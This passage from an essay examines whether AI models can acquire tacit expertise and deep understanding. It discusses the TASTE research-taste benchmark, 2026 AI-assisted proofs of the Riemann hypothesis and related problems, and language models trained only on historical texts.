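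Christiano's scheme therefore depends on whether an episode is long enough to contain the whole task that brings out the skill. A professional translator might translate 2,500 words in a day, which is enough for a letter or a news article, but a novel of 100,000 words takes about forty days. If a different worker translated each day's portion, a glossary could keep the names consistent, and a page of notes could record that two characters address each other formally until chapter 30. A gradual change in the narrator's voice would be harder to convey in notes. One-day episodes would therefore lose far less than limiting an overseer to very short queries, but they would give up some of the security that such queries offer.

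Short recordings would probably capture only part of a mathematician's tacit knowledge. She may need just a minute to sense that a proposed lemma is false, and a recording of that minute would include the judgement. But her sense that a three-year project is going wrong may depend on having the whole project in mind, which a one-day recording can't contain.

### Judging research proposals

Testing models' research judgement is one way to check whether they have picked up tacit expertise, and the task is short enough for one episode. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The proposed experiments haven't been done, so there is no correct answer and the test measures agreement with the researchers.

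Baig and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, first scoring it alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal, so each judgement fitted easily into a short episode.

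When the researchers worked alone, any two of them preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When researchers had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence in their judgements, researchers outside the discussion agreed with them 68 per cent of the time. For every other group of judgements, agreement was between 42 and 59 per cent. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, on which they estimated that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time.

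In the recorded discussions, 17 per cent of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9 per cent because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can fix either problem with a sentence, as with the laser's wire. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21 per cent from different views of what makes research valuable. These expectations and views are closer to the judgement people develop over years, and it is much less clear that a note could pass them on.

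Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. The others scored as low as about 41 per cent, and none of them was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agentic tasks.

### What 92 pairs can show

If each pair were an independent coin toss, the margin of error on a model's score would be about 10 percentage points either way:

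$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

A model that guessed would score 60 per cent or more about 4 per cent of the time. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would score that high. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs aren't independent, with some proposals appearing in as many as ten of them. The test therefore can't rank the models, and Fable 5's lead over guessing could be luck. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, and from 46 to 58 per cent in a version where it scored each proposal separately, which is some evidence that its lead isn't luck.

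The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more reliable, but its size is uncertain. Baig and colleagues could check the human figure on only 85 pairs, and had to estimate it by combining scores from different people. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the 17-point gap could plausibly be as small as about 4 points or as large as about 30. The comparison also favours the researchers because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone.

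Some of the gap may come from models misunderstanding the task. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall average was 60 per cent, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, though they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their scores on those pairs by 17 points.

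The choice of proposals may also have made the test unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 wrote them all and helped filter out the weaker ones, so the remaining faults were probably ones that models tend to miss.

TASTE also leaves open whether imitation can capture research judgement, because nobody had trained these models to imitate the ten researchers. Baig and colleagues did put examples of the researchers' preferences in the models' input. This helped only some models, and models often used the examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked. A translation model learns from millions of examples written by people who largely agree about what sounds right, whereas a young research field has few such examples and much less agreement.

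Two other tests suggest that the result depends heavily on which part of research judgement a test measures. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison penalises a good idea that nobody published, but it does not rely on the opinions of ten people.

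In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found that a model was better than human experts at designing experiments. Models and 24 experts worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. They chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate program wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, meaning that it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score, though the uncertainty range is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). Each problem came with a score, and the model could learn from one experiment before choosing the next, whereas the researchers in TASTE had to judge a proposal before anyone had tried it.

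A direct test of imitation would be fairly cheap. Recording 3,000 expert judgements at ten minutes each would take about 63 working days and cost about $31,000 at $500 a day. Researchers could train a model's weights on these judgements, then test the model on new proposals from the same field, and again a year later, after the field had changed. If the model matched the experts at first but later fell behind people who had kept working, it would have captured the experts' judgement at the time of recording but not how that judgement developed.

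## What AI's recent discoveries show about slow understanding

In the year that models struggled to predict which research proposals experts would prefer, they also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A formula called li(x) estimates how many primes there are up to x. If the hypothesis is true, the real number, π(x), stays close to that estimate for every x above 2,657:

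$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

The formula predicts 78,628 primes up to a million, and there are actually 78,498. The gap of 130 is well inside the limit of about 550.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community confirmed it the next day.

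### Six weeks with a model

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives Alpöge's timeline of the work, which covers 41 days. It starts on 6 October with a result OpenAI had just announced and ends on 16 November with a generalised form of the hypothesis. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

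Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which settles a related question about equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, you build a polynomial that is zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, and a repeated zero counts as often as it repeats. If the polynomial vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then

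$$N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. You can recognise a repeated zero because the slope is also zero there, as it is for (x − 3)² at x = 3. Whole numbers have no slope, so it was unclear what could serve the same purpose as repeated zeros in a proof about primes.

Alpöge had a toy problem that combined two useful ideas, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then suggested imitating repetition with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Surprisingly, the chain's length grows with the square root of the range of primes, so primes up to a million would need about a thousand lifts.

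So years of human work contributed to this proof. As a student, Alpöge planned to attack the hypothesis decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. But the proof also uses a lot of mathematics he hadn't mastered, and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the toy problem, or recognized its importance, without him.

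Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a 900-page draft proof, without AI, and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through it, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

### Results with less human guidance

An earlier result about the same problem involved no mathematician until the checking stage. The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

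Sumner asked it to try again. This time Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical tests and checked one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

Many copies of a model worked on pieces of a problem and communicated in writing, which is close to what Christiano proposed. Anthropic attributes both sessions to one research version of Claude and mentions no training in between, so the result seems to have come from more search and better notes, not from lasting changes to the weights. Claude wrote 31 million tokens in total, or about 23 million words, which would take a person roughly 190 eight-hour days to read.

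OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down after a smooth start. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's account. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and reached a proposed solution in 88 hours. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. Different groups explored different versions of the problem. When one version produced a result about the simpler Euler equations, that result went back into the search, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combined insights from the groups.

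If all the agents ran for the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work in less than four days. That equals 110,000 eight-hour days, or about a tenth of the six-level tree described earlier. The amount of human guidance is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether their private sessions with Codex had informed OpenAI's work.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Williams puts the number of significant results at 706. One manuscript dealt with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis the following month. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls calling the October release "arguably the most earth-shattering event in the entire history of mathematics", but he now thinks that description may belong to the Riemann proof.

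### New concepts or new connections

In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Poincaré's idea on the omnibus was such a connection, whereas the inventors of calculus had to create new concepts.

Anthropic describes the result about zeros as a connection. Claude combined recent work by several number theorists with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Claude's main new step was to treat the zeros on the line and any zeros off it together in one calculation. This took some daring, but a specialist who knew both bodies of work could have understood it at once.

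The Riemann proof also uses many established tools. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and shows that the difficulty lies mainly in one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The estimate relies on theta lifts, Galois representations (which describe the symmetries of equations) and bounds from Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory. The remaining steps, from the estimate to the hypothesis, are much better understood.

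But a new arrangement of old tools can become a new concept. Mathematicians may come to see a long chain of theta lifts as what repetition means for whole numbers, much as they once extended the idea of a number to include zero. Checking the proof in Lean can't show whether this has happened. Every definition in a Lean proof unpacks into earlier definitions, so everything in it can formally be expressed in the old terms, as is also true of calculus. Conceptual change, as Carey describes it, concerns what a person can think with, and someone has to understand the proof to judge that.

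Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. Mathematicians have started on the easier parts. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the difficult estimate to thirteen further statements but doesn't prove them. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that also leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. Neither account proves the part most likely to contain a new concept.

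### A result that arrived before the understanding

The original proof has about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge and Claude also drafted a version in ordinary prose, but Alpöge decided not to publish it; it was more than 250,000 pages long. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

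This case shows the difference between producing results and developing intellectually more clearly than any of the thought experiments did. If Anthropic started a fresh copy of the same model the next day, the copy's weights would contain nothing from those 41 days, so it would have to work from the files.

Good notes can improve quickly, though. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same theorems. A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, and the group also made an easier-to-read edition of 300,000 lines. Still, the group did in days what mathematicians often take years to do with a difficult proof.

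Tao calls this work digestion. On the day of the announcement, he listed three new results from most to least "digested" (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The first was a proof about the Euler equations, also produced with a lot of help from AI, that people could already read. The Riemann result came last. In a lecture earlier that year, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof".

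The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. On their view, a proof that nobody has yet understood isn't really a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true whatever one calls the Lean files, and mathematicians can now rely on the hundreds of theorems that assumed it. But the philosophers are right that mathematicians wanted more than the answer. The mathematician Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing mathematics may no longer be the difficult part of the profession.

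The length of the proof is also relevant to Yudkowsky's dilemma about workers who run a program they don't understand. Lean removes most of the danger here because it rejects false theorems, however the search produced them. An overseer judging whether a long plan for a company or government was safe would have no such checker.

### Why these results don't isolate imitation

Developers train such models by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation. If a model writes 1,000 attempts at a lemma and Lean accepts two, training can make the steps in those two more likely, even if no mathematician ever wrote anything similar. Lean's verdict provides the training signal, as the result of the game does for AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". If so, the proof is better evidence about learning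 from tests than about copying people.

A checker also helps while the model is working. If each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If p is only 1 per cent, 500 attempts have a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and Lean identifies which attempt worked. Voting, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, would be useless here because the right answer would rarely be the most common one.

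Lean can't determine which lemmas are worth proving, however. Most true statements about whole numbers are useless for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude had to choose among them. Its suggestion about the length of the chain was one such choice, and Alpöge considered it astonishing. The suggestion is evidence of mathematical judgement, but it doesn't show whether Claude acquired that judgement by imitating mathematicians or by practising on problems with checkable answers.

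The models also start with much of what mathematicians have written down. Alpöge spent years learning tools from across number theory, while Claude already had many of the same tools before the first conversation. Its starting knowledge, K in the bound U ≤ K + L(T), includes the published results of many long human careers. During the work on zeros, the subagents also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had made the same discovery.

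Before these results, Byrnes thought language models might match what a sealed group of geniuses could do in about a minute, and he explained their success at day-long programming tasks by the enormous amount of code they had read. The first remark now looks too pessimistic as a practical guide, since six weeks of conversation produced a proof that generations of mathematicians had failed to find. But Claude had Lean, the research literature and a number theorist, while Byrnes's geniuses were sealed off. Byrnes could also extend his second remark by saying that the proof recombines a century of published mathematics.

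If recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, however, a system may not need the demanding kind of learning Byrnes describes to get results that people had expected to take decades. His claim about development would still stand, because none of the published accounts shows a model building a lasting field of its own and learning from it as people do. But the claim would matter less in practice, at least in subjects where a computer can check the work.

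### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can remove one of these complications by training a model only on texts written before a discovery. If the model then made the discovery, it couldn't have been repeating what it had read.

Michael Hla trained *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion weights, on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905. He had already made a similar model whose training data stops at 1900. GPT-1905's training data covers Max Planck's early work on radiation and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but predates special relativity and the photon, both of which Einstein introduced in 1905. Hla's sample prompt is "The luminiferous aether", the name for the medium that physicists of the time believed carried light.

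Forty billion tokens is about 180 times as much text as a person could read in the 11,000 hours it takes to become a chess master. But Hla's model is tiny by present standards, and it can take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. Claude wrote roughly 15,000 times as much while working on the zeta function. Hla's model would lose the start of its argument after a few pages, so we would learn little about long written reasoning if it failed.

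The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion weights. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court records from before 1931. When asked about 2026, Talkie predicted that steamships would cross from London to New York in ten days. It also described a second world war as unlikely. The developers then measured how improbable nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events were according to the model. The improbability rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

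Talkie's developers also ran what amounts to a small version of Byrnes's linear algebra test. They showed their old-text models a few programs in Python, which first appeared in 1991, and asked for new ones. Every correct answer was either a single line or a slight change to an example. In the best one, Talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing the addition to subtraction. That required the idea of undoing an operation, which it could have learned from any Victorian arithmetic book. Larger models did better, so these poor results don't show what a still larger one could do.

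Sometimes a model trained on old text gives no sign that it lacks a concept. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) asked the model for an SVG, a kind of computer drawing, of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie responded with a description of one that somebody had supposedly generated in 1860. Like the children who put people inside a hollow earth, it fitted an unfamiliar word into what it had already learned.

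### How knowledge of the future gets in

Keeping later knowledge out is hard. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out such material, but Talkie still contained some knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. If one token in a million came from a later period, 260 billion tokens would include 260,000 of them, enough to fill two books about the discovery the researchers hoped the model would make.

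The old texts also lose information when a computer converts the scanned pages into text. Models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. A misread symbol does more damage to a formula than to prose, so mathematical physics is probably among the worst-affected subjects.

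Modern models used in training introduce a different kind of leak. To turn Talkie into a chatbot, its developers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose between its answers, then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, one smaller version wrote in numbered lists, like an internet article. A judge trained on modern physics might similarly favour answers closer to it, without stating a modern fact itself. The developers hope eventually to use old-text models as the judges.

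One could also test a modern model on a discovery described without its usual vocabulary. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite well-known scientific solutions as puzzles in plain terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This takes much less compute than training a model from scratch, and it can use the most capable models available. But the discovery is still in their weights, so a model that recognises the puzzle may recall the solution instead of working it out.

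### Asking a model for relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie is unsuitable for this test because its training texts run to 1930. In April 2026 its developers were planning a successor about as capable as GPT-3 for that summer, and they expected to collect more than a trillion tokens of old text eventually. They also planned to add languages other than English, which is essential for relativity because Einstein wrote his early papers in German and the mathematics he needed had appeared in French.

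Even with the right texts, the examiner can give the answer away. Special relativity is a simpler case. Suppose a clock ticks each time a flash of light crosses the distance L between two mirrors, so that a tick takes L/c, where c is the speed of light. If the clock moves sideways at speed v, the light has to follow a longer, slanted path. Assuming it still travels at c, Pythagoras's theorem gives the new time t:

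$$(ct)^2 = L^2 + (vt)^2, \qquad t = \frac{L/c}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

When a clock moves past an observer at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the observer measures each tick as taking 1.25 times as long. This result is strange, but deriving it takes only school algebra once you assume that light has the same speed for every observer. A prompt that includes this assumption supplies the conceptual step, and even one that only lists the three or four experiments that later proved important supplies part of it, because a physicist in 1904 had hundreds of experiments to consider and didn't know which ones mattered.

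Hindsight can also bias how the examiner reads the answers. If each answer has a 1 in 500 chance of suggesting that time might depend on motion, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 answers will do so. An examiner who knows relativity will notice that answer and may see it as a discovery, but the model would have no basis for choosing it over the other 999 and building on it.

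For general relativity, an examiner could rely on a measurement instead of opinion. By 1911 astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. A model could test its theories against that figure, much as Claude tested its ideas against known zeros. But in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall matched the figure by changing the power of distance in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. A model that made the same adjustment would pass the test without any new idea about gravity.
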